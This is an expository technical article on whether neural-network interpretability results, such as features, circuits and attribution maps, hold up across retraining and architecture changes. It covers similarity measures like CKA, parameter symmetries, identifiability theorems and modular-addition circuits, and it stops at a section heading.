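# Do interpretability results hold up when a neural network is retrained or its architecture changed?

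## What is being compared, and how similarity is measured

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what a trained neural network has learned and how it arrives at its outputs. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. Its adjustable numbers, called weights, start at random values, and training gradually changes them until the network does its task well. The order of the training examples is also random, as is, in many set-ups, the choice of which units the training procedure temporarily switches off at each step (dropout). Two training runs that differ only in these random choices end with different weights but usually have nearly the same accuracy.

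Researchers usually study a single trained copy of a network, but their findings tend to read as claims about the architecture, the task, or neural networks in general. Whether those broader claims are justified depends on whether the findings still hold when someone retrains the network or trains a different architecture on the same data. Testing this requires choosing which objects to compare and how to measure their similarity, and measuring similarity is the harder part.

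### Neurons, features and the tools that describe them

A neuron is one unit of a layer. It takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, applies a simple nonlinear function, and outputs a single number, its activation. Convolutional networks, the classic design for images, apply each small filter at every position in the image. In these networks, "neuron" means a whole channel, which is one filter's output at all positions.

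A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle or a floppy ear. Some features are represented by a single neuron, and others by a direction, which is a weighted combination of many neurons in a layer. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The paper calls such a neuron polysemantic, and it calls the spreading of one feature over neurons that mainly do something else superposition. Because of superposition, a large language model probably has many more features than its millions of neurons, according to the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability articles. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers think performs a particular computation, such as the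 part of InceptionV1 that detects a car from windows at the top and wheels at the bottom.

A random seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. A retrained network has the same architecture and data as the original but a different seed. Experiments differ in how many of the random choices they vary. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) varied only the starting weights, so the starting weights alone account for the differences they measured.

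A feature visualisation is an image optimised to strongly activate a chosen neuron, direction or output. The optimisation typically starts from noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the activation. Everything in the finished image is there because it made the neuron fire more, so Olah and colleagues treat the image as causal evidence. It can miss a second kind of input that excites the same neuron, so they look at it alongside the natural photographs that produce the highest activations.

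An attribution map gives each part of a single input a score meant to show how much that part contributed to the output. For a photograph that a network classifies as a dog, the map is usually a heat map over the pixels. One of the simplest methods takes the gradient of the "dog" output with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained on the activations of the network being studied. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of the few directions in a large learned dictionary that correspond to the nonzero numbers. Each dictionary entry, with its direction and its activation, is called a latent. Researchers hope that each latent represents one feature, whereas a neuron mixes several.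 Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 32,768 latents each on a single layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model.

### The universality hypothesis

*Zoom In* provides the standard wording of the expectation that findings carry over from one network to another: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." This claim, called universality, follows two others: that features are the basic units of neural networks, and that weights connect them into circuits. Olah and colleagues call all three claims deliberately speculative. They offer only anecdotal evidence for universality, as they describe it, chiefly that a couple of low-level visual features, including curve detectors, turned up in several architectures.

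The claim covers both features and circuits, across different seeds, architectures and tasks. Retraining one architecture on the same data is therefore about the easiest test of it. If features don't recur even then, the wider claim is doubtful, but if they do, we learn rather little about whether they would recur in a different architecture.

Olah and colleagues also want stronger evidence than correlation. They would want somebody to characterise a feature thoroughly in one model, show that the same feature forms in many others, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects it to its neighbours. Correlation is not enough because different features can be active on the same images. A fur texture detector in one network and a dog body detector in another will fire together most of the time on ordinary photographs, since fur and dogs usually appear together, but a photograph of a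 fur coat would presumably activate only the fur detector. Nearly all large comparisons use weaker evidence than Olah and colleagues want, because nobody can examine thousands of neurons by hand.

*Zoom In* suggests that if universality holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile a kind of periodic table of visual features and look for those features in each new model. If universality is mostly false, they would have to focus on a few models of particular importance to society and hope that those models stop changing every year.

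### What can vary, and what "equivalent" can mean

When two groups publish different lists of features for nominally the same network, the model itself may differ because one group retrained it or used another architecture. The tool may also differ while the model stays fixed, because an SAE has its own random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the activations of one unchanged model, with the same data in the same order, to see how far the dictionaries agree. Finally, the groups may use different matching procedures, meaning everything between the raw activations and the published number, including the choice of inputs.

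An experimenter who retrains a model and then fits a new SAE to each copy has changed both the model and the SAE, so a low overlap between the two dictionaries could come from either change. Only refitting the SAE to one fixed copy shows how much disagreement to expect when the model has not changed.

Two networks are functionally equivalent if they compute the same output for every possible input. Testing a finite number of inputs cannot establish this, so it has to be proved from the weights. For example, reordering the neurons in a layer and rearranging their connections to match leaves the function unchanged. A weaker condition is that two networks make the same predictions on a set of test data, though they may differ on other inputs.

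Requiring two networks to reach the same accuracy is an even weaker condition. Two classifiers that are each right on 85% of the test images may fail on entirely different images, so that exactly one of them is right on 30% of the set. Even if their errors were statistically independent, exactly one would be right on 25.5%. To learn whether two networks fail on the same images, one has to count the errors they share and subtract the number expected by chance given their accuracies.

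Retrained networks are normally considered equivalent only because their accuracy is similar. Mehrer and colleagues trained ten networks of one design on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and the networks' accuracy ranged from 84.4% to 85.9%. Fung, Murty and Rahnev (2025) reported in a conference presentation, *Large behavioral differences among deep neural networks that share the same architecture*, that such networks can differ greatly in their individual decisions. Statisticians use the term Rashomon set for all the models whose performance lies within a stated tolerance of the best, whether or not they work by the same mechanism.

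All of these senses concern outputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of the available measures, calls comparisons of outputs functional and comparisons of intermediate activations representational, and warns that each gives only a partial view. Interpretability claims are mostly about network internals, so what follows relies mostly on representational measures.

### Matching units one by one

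The usual starting point is activation correlation. One runs both networks on the same inputs and records how strongly every unit responds to each. For unit i of the first network, with activation Xᵢ, mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, and unit j of the second, with activation Yⱼ and its own mean and standard deviation, the correlation is

r(i, j) = E[(Xᵢ − μᵢ)(Yⱼ − μⱼ)] / (σᵢσⱼ),

where E is the average over inputs. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, computed it over the validation images of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and for convolutional layers over positions within the image too. They chose correlation because it does not depend on the scale of a unit's activations. A more general measure of statistical dependence, mutual information, gave them qualitatively the same picture, with seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer unchanged.

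The latents of two SAEs trained on the same model are directions in the same activation space, so Paulo and Belrose could compare them directly by the cosine similarity of their vectors. Separately trained models don't share a coordinate system, so researchers must instead compare how their units respond to the same inputs.

Either way, the result is a table of similarities, which a matching rule then uses to pair the units. Nearest-counterpart matching, which Li and colleagues call semi-matching, pairs each unit with the most similar unit in the other network and allows repeats. One-to-one matching gives each unit a different partner and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity. Networks with thousands of units have too many possible pairings to check one by one, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one efficiently.

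A small example shows how far the rules can diverge. Units a1, a2 and a3 of one network have these correlations with units b1, b2 and b3 of another:

| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| a2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| a3 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

Nearest-counterpart matching pairs both a1 and a2 with b1, and a3 with b2, for an average correlation of (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.80)/3, or 0.88. One-to-one matching can use b1 only once. Its highest possible total is 1.90, from pairing a2 with b1, a3 with b2, and a1 with b3 at a correlation of 0.20, so the average falls to 0.63. If the threshold for calling a unit "shared" is a correlation of 0.7, nearest-counterpart matching counts all three units as shared, and one-to-one matching counts two.

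One-to-one matching leaves a1 without a close match, even though a1 has the closest counterpart of any unit, with a correlation of 0.95. Anyone who read only the one-to-one list would conclude that the second network lacks this feature. The pairing that matches a1 with b1 and a2 with b3 has a total correlation of 1.85, barely below the best total, so a little noise in the correlations could leave a2 without a close match instead. Nearest-counterpart matching depends on which network one starts from. Starting from the second network, the best partners of b1, b2 and b3 have correlations of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.25, which average 0.67, and only two of the three units clear the threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.85 reduces the count from the first network's side to two of three under nearest-counterpart matching and one of three under one-to-one matching.

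Li and colleagues considered a realistic case of this, in which one network might devote six filters to human faces and another five. One-to-one matching then pairs five of the six well but leaves the sixth with an almost unrelated filter, although both networks represent faces well. Which rule is better therefore depends on the question. Nearest-counterpart matching suits the question of whether a given feature has any analogue in the other network. One-to-one matching is stricter because it also requires the same number of units per feature, so it penalises a network that uses two near-copies where the other uses one.

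The choice sometimes matters little in real data. Paulo and Belrose computed both scores for their SAEs and found that the vast majority of latents had the same value under each. Li and colleagues found that the two assignments coincided for most units of their image classifiers, but where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match.

### Comparing whole layers

Any rule that pairs single units presupposes that single units are the right things to pair. Take two units x1 and x2 that are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and rotate them by 45 degrees:

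y1 = (x1 + x2)/√2, y2 = (x2 − x1)/√2.

The new pair carries the same information, since rotating back recovers x1 and x2. Yet the strongest correlation between either new unit and x1 or x2 is 1/√2, about 0.71. Both new units therefore count as "shared" at a threshold of 0.7, but neither does at 0.75. Correlations can fall further with more units. A suitable rotation of four uncorrelated units of equal variance leaves every new unit correlated at only 0.5 with each old one, and with sixty-four units the correlation is 0.125.

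Measures of whole layers avoid this problem. The best known is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought to the comparison of neural networks. Let X be a table with one row for each of n inputs and one column for each unit of a layer, let Y be the same for the other network, and subtract from every column its mean. Linear CKA is then

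CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared covariances between every unit of one layer and every unit of the other (apart from a constant factor), and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. There is another route to the same number. For each network, tabulate how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs, then compare the two tables entry by entry. No step of this requires anyone to say which unit corresponds to which.

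For the rotated pair, XᵀX is a constant c times the identity matrix because x1 and x2 are uncorrelated with equal variance. The numerator is 2c² and each factor of the denominator is √2·c, so CKA is exactly 1. It stays at 1 under any rotation or uniform rescaling of the layer.

Kornblith and colleagues deliberately designed CKA so that some reversible linear changes lower it below 1. They proved that an index which ignores all such changes gives the same score to every full-rank layer with at least as many units as there are inputs, which makes it useless for wide layers. They also argued that scale carries information, because the directions of largest variance tend to recur across retrained networks. But multiplying x1 by ten while leaving x2 alone lowers CKA from 1 to 0.71, even though each unit still correlates perfectly with its original and the network's output stays the same if the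 next layer divides the corresponding weights by ten, so CKA and matching by correlation fail in opposite cases.

Under this formula, directions of large variance also dominate the score. Suppose two layers share a unit with variance 10, and each has a second unit with variance 1 that is unrelated to anything in the other layer. CKA is 0.99, even though half the units in each layer have no counterpart in the other. This matters for interpretability because a rare or faint feature could differ completely between two networks with almost no effect on the score.

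Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA on ten copies of a convolutional network trained from different starting weights. For each layer, they found the most similar layer in another copy and checked whether it was at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and at most 15.1% for methods based on canonical correlation, an older statistical technique. On Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, every measure did reasonably well. These results are good evidence that CKA orders layers sensibly but no evidence that individual features recur, because the correct layer can score highest whether its score is 0.9 or 0.5.

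Representational similarity analysis, which comes from neuroscience, is a similar method. Mehrer and colleagues showed each network 1,000 test images, computed the distance between the activations for every pair of images, and correlated the resulting 499,500 distances across networks. In the last convolutional layer, the squared correlation was 44% when they defined distance by correlation and 74% when they used ordinary Euclidean distance on the same networks and images. When they averaged the activations within each of the ten categories before computing the correlation distance, it was 88%. So the retrained networks agreed well on how categories lie relative to one another and much less on the individual images within a category, which the 44% figure alone would not have shown.

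Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is a looser measure still. For each input, it finds the k closest other inputs in each network and reports the fraction that the two lists share. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) rank such criteria by strength, so that any pair of models that meets a stronger criterion also meets the weaker ones. A distortion that changes distances without changing their order leaves every neighbour list the same but can lower CKA, so two studies of the same pair of models can reach opposite conclusions without either making an error. With k fixed, the nearest neighbours in a larger test set are closer to each input, so the overlap measures agreement at a finer scale.

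### What chance alone would produce

Many similarity measures give unrelated layers a score above zero, so a score has to be compared with the level expected by chance. If two layers are statistically independent, the covariances between their units would be zero with infinitely many inputs, but a finite sample gives small nonzero values. CKA squares these values before adding them, so they don't cancel out. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the chance level of CKA therefore grows in proportion to d/n, the number of units over the number of inputs, as long as that ratio is small. For two layers of Gaussian noise it is roughly d/(n + d), so two such layers score about 0.5 when each has as many units as there are test inputs. Neighbour overlap is much less affected, because its chance level, k/(n − 1) for k neighbours, doesn't depend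 on the width of the layer. For ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, it is about 1%.

Searching for the best match inflates similarity scores further. Many studies compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the maximum, but the expected maximum rises with the number of layer pairs even when the layers are unrelated. Matching each unit to its most similar counterpart has the same problem. Over 100 independent inputs, the best of 4,096 unrelated candidates will correlate with a given unit at about 0.35. Over 1,000 inputs, that correlation drops to a little above 0.1.

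Gröger and colleagues propose correcting the score by shuffling. They keep the first network's activations fixed, permute the second network's inputs so that the rows no longer correspond, and recompute the score, repeating this hundreds of times. A high percentile of these shuffled scores, τ, becomes the new zero. The calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), where s is the original score, or zero if s is below τ. If the original analysis took the maximum over layers, every shuffled run must do the same.

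Whether and how to calibrate similarity scores is open to dispute. Gröger and colleagues found that calibration largely removed an apparent growth of CKA with model size. Shi and colleagues reply that calibrating the maximum score over layers can itself erase such a trend. For the LLaMA-1 language models, it changed a trend of 0.68 to −0.85, while calibrated scores at a fixed layer, either in the middle or at the end of the network, kept the original sign. A shuffled baseline tests only whether the networks agree more than unrelated data would. Measuring how much of the agreement comes from training, rather than from architecture and inputs, requires a comparison with untrained networks. Kornblith and colleagues made this comparison and found that similarity to untrained networks was much lower.

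A percentage of "shared" features can therefore be interpreted only with its matching rule, threshold and chance baseline. Paulo and Belrose count a latent as shared only if one-to-one matching on the encoder vectors and one-to-one matching on the decoder vectors pair it with the same latent, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both. We can estimate the chance baseline. Activation vectors in Pythia 160M have 768 dimensions, so the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given direction has a cosine of about 0.15 with it. Learned directions are not evenly spread, so the true chance level is probably somewhat higher, but 0.7 should still be well above it.

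## What mathematics says about uniqueness

Part of the disagreement between two trained networks can be explained without an experiment. Many changes to a network's weights, called parameter-space symmetries, leave its output the same for every possible input. Which of these equivalent networks a training run reaches is partly a matter of chance. According to *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026), a quantity that changes under such a symmetry is a property of those particular weights, not of the function the network has learned.

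Whether this counts against an interpretability result depends on whether the result is about the network's function or its weights. A claim that the output depends on certain pixels is about the function, so it ought to hold for every functionally equivalent copy. A claim about how the network arrives at its output is about the weights, so it may be true of one network but false of another that computes the same function in a different way.

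### Reordering and rescaling neurons

A network with one hidden layer and no biases computes W₂σ(W₁x), where σ is a nonlinear function applied to each neuron separately. Replacing W₁ by PW₁ and W₂ by W₂Pᵀ, where P is a permutation matrix, reorders the neurons without changing the output, because σ(PW₁x) = Pσ(W₁x) and Pᵀ cancels P. As *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) points out, any other transformation that commutes with σ also gives a symmetry. The common nonlinearity ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero, satisfies ReLU(αz) = αReLU(z) for any positive α, so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the output unchanged. In networks that use the S-shaped function tanh, changing the sign of both a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights has the same effect (Zhao, Walters and Yu, *Symmetry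 in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a 2025 survey).

The neurons in a layer of ten can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. Standard training treats the neurons of a layer alike and draws their starting weights from the same distribution, so every ordering is equally likely. If neuron 7 detects curves in one network, a retrained network can also have a curve detector in that layer, but it is no more likely to be neuron 7 than any other neuron.

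Rescaling a neuron changes the size of its activations and weights, but not its correlations or the ranking of the images that activate it most. Tracing a circuit by following the largest weights can therefore give different circuits for two networks that compute the same function. Multiplying each weight by the typical activation of the neuron it comes from solves this only for the rescaled neuron's outgoing weights, because the changes in weight and activation cancel. The incoming weights come from neurons whose activations haven't changed, so those products still change by the rescaling factor. In networks with batch normalisation, which brings each neuron's input to a standard mean and spread, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number doesn't change its activation at all.

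Some symmetries exist only at particular weight settings. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) gives the example of two identical hidden neurons, whose outgoing weights can change without affecting the network's output as long as their sum stays the same. Suppose these weights are 3 and 1 in one network and 4 and 0 in an otherwise identical one. Deleting the second neuron, a standard way to test whether a neuron belongs to a circuit, changes the output of the first network but not of the other, and both results are correct.

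Zhao and colleagues cite theorems from the early 1990s which show that, under known conditions, two tanh networks that compute the same function have the same architecture and the same weights, up to reordering neurons and changing signs. Such networks would therefore match neuron by neuron. ReLU networks have no such general guarantee, because they can have "hidden" symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) proves that if every layer of a fully connected network is at least as wide as the input, a set of weight settings of positive measure has no hidden symmetries, though this set may be a small fraction of all settings. According to Zhao and colleagues, experiments found that networks without hidden symmetries become more common with width and rarer with depth.

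Retrained networks don't compute exactly the same function, so exact symmetries can explain only part of their differences. But these symmetries may explain much of the distance between the networks' weights. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* mentions work suggesting that networks trained from different starting weights are close together once their neurons are reordered.

### Rotating the residual stream

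A transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for every word or word fragment of the text. Each block of the network reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. Take a block that adds W_out σ(W_in x) to x, and let Q be an orthogonal matrix, which is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Replace W_in by W_in Qᵀ and W_out by QW_out, and feed in Qx instead of x. The block now adds

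QW_out σ(W_in QᵀQx) = QW_out σ(W_in x),

which is the old result, rotated. If one rotates the initial word vectors in the same way and undoes the rotation at the final layer, the network's output stays the same.

*SliceGPT* (2024) proves this for whole transformers, provided that the normalisation between blocks commutes with rotation. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, and this commutes because rotation doesn't change a vector's length. RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. That step doesn't commute, so one must first absorb the scales into the neighbouring weights, as *QuaRot* (2024) notes. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. A transformer with LayerNorm therefore lacks the symmetry, but *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large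 Language Models* (2026) describes how to rewrite it as an equivalent network with RMSNorm.

The weights of attention heads, which move information between words, can change in even more ways without affecting the output. A head computes where to attend by multiplying "query" and "key" vectors, and only their product affects the output. Applying any invertible matrix to the queries and the matching inverse to the keys therefore leaves the attention pattern unchanged. This means that a single coordinate of a query vector has no fixed meaning.

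| Symmetry | What it changes | What it leaves the same |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering neurons | The index at which a feature appears | Feature visualisations, attribution maps, CKA, circuits apart from their labels |
| Rescaling a ReLU neuron | Sizes of weights and activations, rankings based on them, CKA | Correlations, the order of a neuron's top images, gradient-based attribution maps |
| Rotating the residual stream | Single coordinates of the stream, and correlations between them | Neurons inside the blocks, attention patterns, CKA, angles between directions in the stream |

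The theorem shows only that rotated copies exist. Whether retraining produces anything like one is a question for experiments.

### Why some axes still matter

The residual stream can be rotated because the rotation cancels before the nonlinearity. A rotation applied inside a block, just before the nonlinearity, would not cancel. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If (1, −1) is first rotated 45 degrees clockwise, it becomes (0, −1.41), which ReLU turns into (0, 0). No rotation can recover (1, 0) from that. An elementwise nonlinearity therefore ties a hidden layer to its own axes, the neurons, which researchers call a privileged basis. This is a good reason to examine single neurons inside a block, but it doesn't guarantee that each represents one feature. For example, the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cats and cars is in a ReLU network.

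By the same reasoning, single coordinates of the residual stream should have no special meaning, but Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that they do. In a language model with 200 million parameters and a 1,280-dimensional residual stream, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that sometimes took extreme values. They measured this with kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher for distributions with heavy tails. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3 but fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation, so the extreme values were tied to the axes.

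Elhage and colleagues then looked for the cause. The heavy tails remained when they replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike. Rotating the trained model hardly changed its test loss, which rules out a dependence on rounding errors when the model runs. They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. These models performed as well as the original, but the heavy tails appeared along the axes in which the blocks did their computation, not along those of the stream. Elhage and colleagues provisionally concluded that the optimiser, Adam, was the most likely cause. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a follow-up on LessWrong, argues that Adam is the cause.

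Adam keeps a running average of the squared gradient for each weight and uses it to scale that weight's steps. Because the scaling is done weight by weight, it depends on the choice of axes. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) proves that rotating the whole problem rotates the path of plain gradient descent in the same way, but generally not Adam's path. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam also trains transformers worse after certain random rotations of the weights, although Elhage and colleagues saw no such effect with their own rotations.

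*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that Adam's dependence on the basis can change the function a network learns. Singh started from copies of a transformer that computed the same function but had different query and key weights, related by a rotation within each attention head. Under gradient descent the copies stay equivalent. Under Adam they separated at the first step, about 10,000 times as far as copies that differed only by a perturbation of 10⁻⁷. By the end of training, their query–key products differed by 56%. The updates of Muon, a newer optimiser, rotate with the weights, and copies trained with it separated only later, at the scale of ordinary numerical noise. Results tied to the axes of a model trained with Adam may therefore not carry over to one trained with Muon, even with the same architecture and data.

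### Implementation invariance

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, propose that an attribution method should give identical attributions for functionally equivalent networks. They call this implementation invariance. They reason that attribution means dividing credit for the output among the inputs, and this definition doesn't involve the steps in between. Gradients satisfy the condition because a function's slope doesn't depend on how a network computes the function.

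A plain gradient can miss input features that matter. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2, but it is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there is zero even though x raised the output. Two methods avoid this by comparing the input with a baseline, such as a black image. Integrated gradients, introduced by Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies each feature's average by the change in that feature. DeepLIFT works backwards through the network and, under its "rescale" rule, replaces the slope of each ReLU with the change in its output divided by the change in its input.

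The difference shows up in a pair of tiny networks from the same paper:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

If x₁ is at least 1, both inner expressions equal x₁ − 1 − ReLU(x₂). If x₁ is below 1, both networks output 0. So f and g are functionally equivalent. Both output 1 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

For integrated gradients, both functions equal ReLU(2t − 1) along the line (3t, t), with t from 0 to 1. The gradient is zero in the first half of the line and (1, −1) in the second, so the average gradient is (0.5, −0.5). Multiplying by the input changes of 3 and 1 gives attributions of (1.5, −0.5) for both networks.

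DeepLIFT gives different attributions for f and g. In f, the input to the final ReLU goes from −1 to 1 while its output goes from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1/2. The two inner ReLUs have multipliers of 1, so the attributions to x₁ and x₂ are 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and −1 × 1/2 = −0.5. In g, the final ReLU has a multiplier of 1, but the input to ReLU(x₁ − 1) goes from −1 to 2 while its output goes from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 2/3. The attributions are 3 × 2/3 = 2 and −1. Both pairs add up to 1, but the threshold reduces the contributions of both inputs in f and only that of x₁ in g.

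These two networks have the same architecture and differ only in their biases. No reordering or rescaling turns one into the other, because the first hidden neuron becomes active at x₁ = 0 in f and at x₁ = 1 in g. This is a hidden symmetry, as described above, and it affects more than DeepLIFT. At x₁ = 0.5 the neuron is active in f and inactive in g, although the two networks give the same output for every input.

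*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad and SHAP, two other popular methods, as implementation-invariant. If such a method gives different maps for two retrained networks with the same input and settings, then, numerical and sampling error aside, the networks compute different functions, even if they make the same predictions on all the test data. Suppose two inputs x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, and one network outputs x₁ while the other outputs x₂. At (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives (1, 0) for the first network and (0, 1) for the second. Both maps are correct, and the networks would disagree on the input (1, 0), which never occurs in the data. With DeepLIFT, the maps may differ because the functions differ or only because their implementations do. More generally, one can build networks that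 behave alike on ordinary data but yield different explanations.

A method that satisfies implementation invariance cannot distinguish f from g, so its maps alone can't show which circuit a network uses.

### When equal outputs fix the hidden layer

Claims about features in a hidden layer would be on firmer ground if the outputs determined that layer. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove that for a large class of models they do determine the last hidden layer, up to a linear map. In these models, which include most classifiers and language models, the probability of a label or next word y is

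p(y | x) = exp(h(x)·w(y)) / Σ exp(h(x)·w(y′)),

where h(x) is the vector of M activations in the last hidden layer, w(y) is the vector of output weights for y, and the sum runs over all labels y′.

The proof is short. Suppose a second model, with activations h̃ and output weights w̃, gives the same probabilities for every input. Then the ratio of the probabilities of any two labels a and b is also the same in both models. The sum cancels from this ratio, and taking logarithms gives

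(w(a) − w(b))·h(x) = (w̃(a) − w̃(b))·h̃(x).

We can now choose M pairs of labels whose difference vectors are linearly independent in each model, and stack these vectors as the rows of two matrices, L and L̃, one for each model. Then Lh(x) = L̃h̃(x), so h̃(x) = L̃⁻¹Lh(x). The matrix L̃⁻¹L therefore converts one model's last layer into the other's for every input x.

If this holds, any property that is a weighted sum of one model's activations is also a weighted sum of the other's. Individual neurons, angles and distances can differ, so two models could satisfy the theorem perfectly and still score poorly on CKA or on matching neurons one to one.

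The proof needs at least M + 1 labels, which is part of what Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. Language models easily have enough labels. GPT-2 has about 50,000 possible next tokens, and the last layer of its smallest version has 768 dimensions. Many image classifiers have too few. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, but the last hidden layer has 1,024 units in InceptionV1 and 2,048 in ResNet-50. With ten classes, as in CIFAR-10, the probabilities can determine at most nine directions of the last layer, however wide it is.

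The theorem also covers only the last hidden layer, whereas most work on features and circuits concerns earlier layers. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 and found that the last layers were much more linearly related across models than the three earlier layers they tested. This result agrees with the theorem, but the four models differ in width and in their output probabilities, so the comparison does not test retraining.

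### Why nearly equal outputs are not enough

Retrained networks never have exactly equal output probabilities. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two models' output probabilities can be arbitrarily close, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, while their last layers are far from linearly related. The KL divergence is a standard measure that averages the difference between the two models' log-probabilities, weighted by the first model's probabilities.

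Two models can have a small KL divergence without having linearly related layers, because labels to which both models assign very low probability add little to the divergence. If one model gives the label "spaceship" a probability of 10⁻⁶ for a photograph of a cat and another gives it 10⁻⁹, the difference adds less than 0.00001 to the KL divergence. But the identifiability proof uses the logarithms of probability ratios, which differ by 6.9 between these two models. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models that arrange the labels differently, then lengthen the output weight vectors, which makes both models more confident. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which would be 1 for linearly related layers, never exceeded 0.001.

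Something similar happened when they retrained a classifier on CIFAR-10 with a last layer of only two dimensions. In one network, truck images lay between automobiles and ships, and in another between automobiles and horses. The test losses were almost equal (1.19 and 1.18), but the mean canonical correlation between the representations was only 0.55. This is evidence that equal performance doesn't imply similar representations. It is weaker evidence about networks with nearly equal outputs, because the KL divergence between these two was about 1.1, and each of the ten classes can have only a few neighbours in two dimensions.

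Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance, which compares log-probabilities and so gives weight to unlikely labels. If two models are within ε of each other by this measure, the dissimilarity of their last layers, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε, where M is the layer's width. The bound is therefore informative only when ε is below 1/(2M). For the two-dimensional CIFAR-10 networks that limit is 0.25, but the measured distance was about 1.55. For a layer as wide as the smallest GPT-2's, the limit would be 0.00065.

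Trained networks may be more alike than these theorems guarantee. On synthetic data, Nielsen and colleagues trained up to twenty copies of each network and found that both the outputs and the last layers became more similar as the width grew from 16 to 256 neurons. Roeder and colleagues also found that linear similarity increased with width in networks trained on CIFAR-10 without labels. Neither theorem predicts this, so researchers have to measure how similar retrained networks are in practice.

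## Small networks whose algorithms have been worked out

Some networks are small enough that a researcher can read the whole algorithm off the weights, then look for the same algorithm in copies trained from other seeds. This comes close to the evidence Olah and colleagues asked for, because it compares how the networks compute, not just which units are active together. The tasks also have exact answers. Addition modulo 59, for example, has only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions, so a researcher can check a network's answer to every one.

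### Adding by rotation

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, with the count returning to 0 when it reaches the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2. Each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. These angles add up to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the position of 2.

Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer adds in this way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the procedure the Clock and describe it in three steps:

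1. The network stores a vector for each number, called its embedding. The embedding places the number a at (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p, p is the modulus and k is a whole number called the frequency.
2. The network multiplies coordinates of the two inputs and combines the products into the coordinates of the summed angle. For example, cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb.
3. For each possible answer c, the network takes the dot product of this new point with (cos wc, sin wc). The result is cos w(a + b − c), which is largest when c is the correct sum.

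With a single frequency, the correct answer scores only slightly higher than the nearest wrong answers. For p = 59, the scores are 1 and 0.994. Adding the scores for frequencies 3, 17 and 44 gives the correct answer 3 and the best wrong answer about 1.94. The gap widens because an answer close to the correct one on one circle is usually far from it on another. Trained networks typically use several frequencies.

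### The Clock and the Pizza

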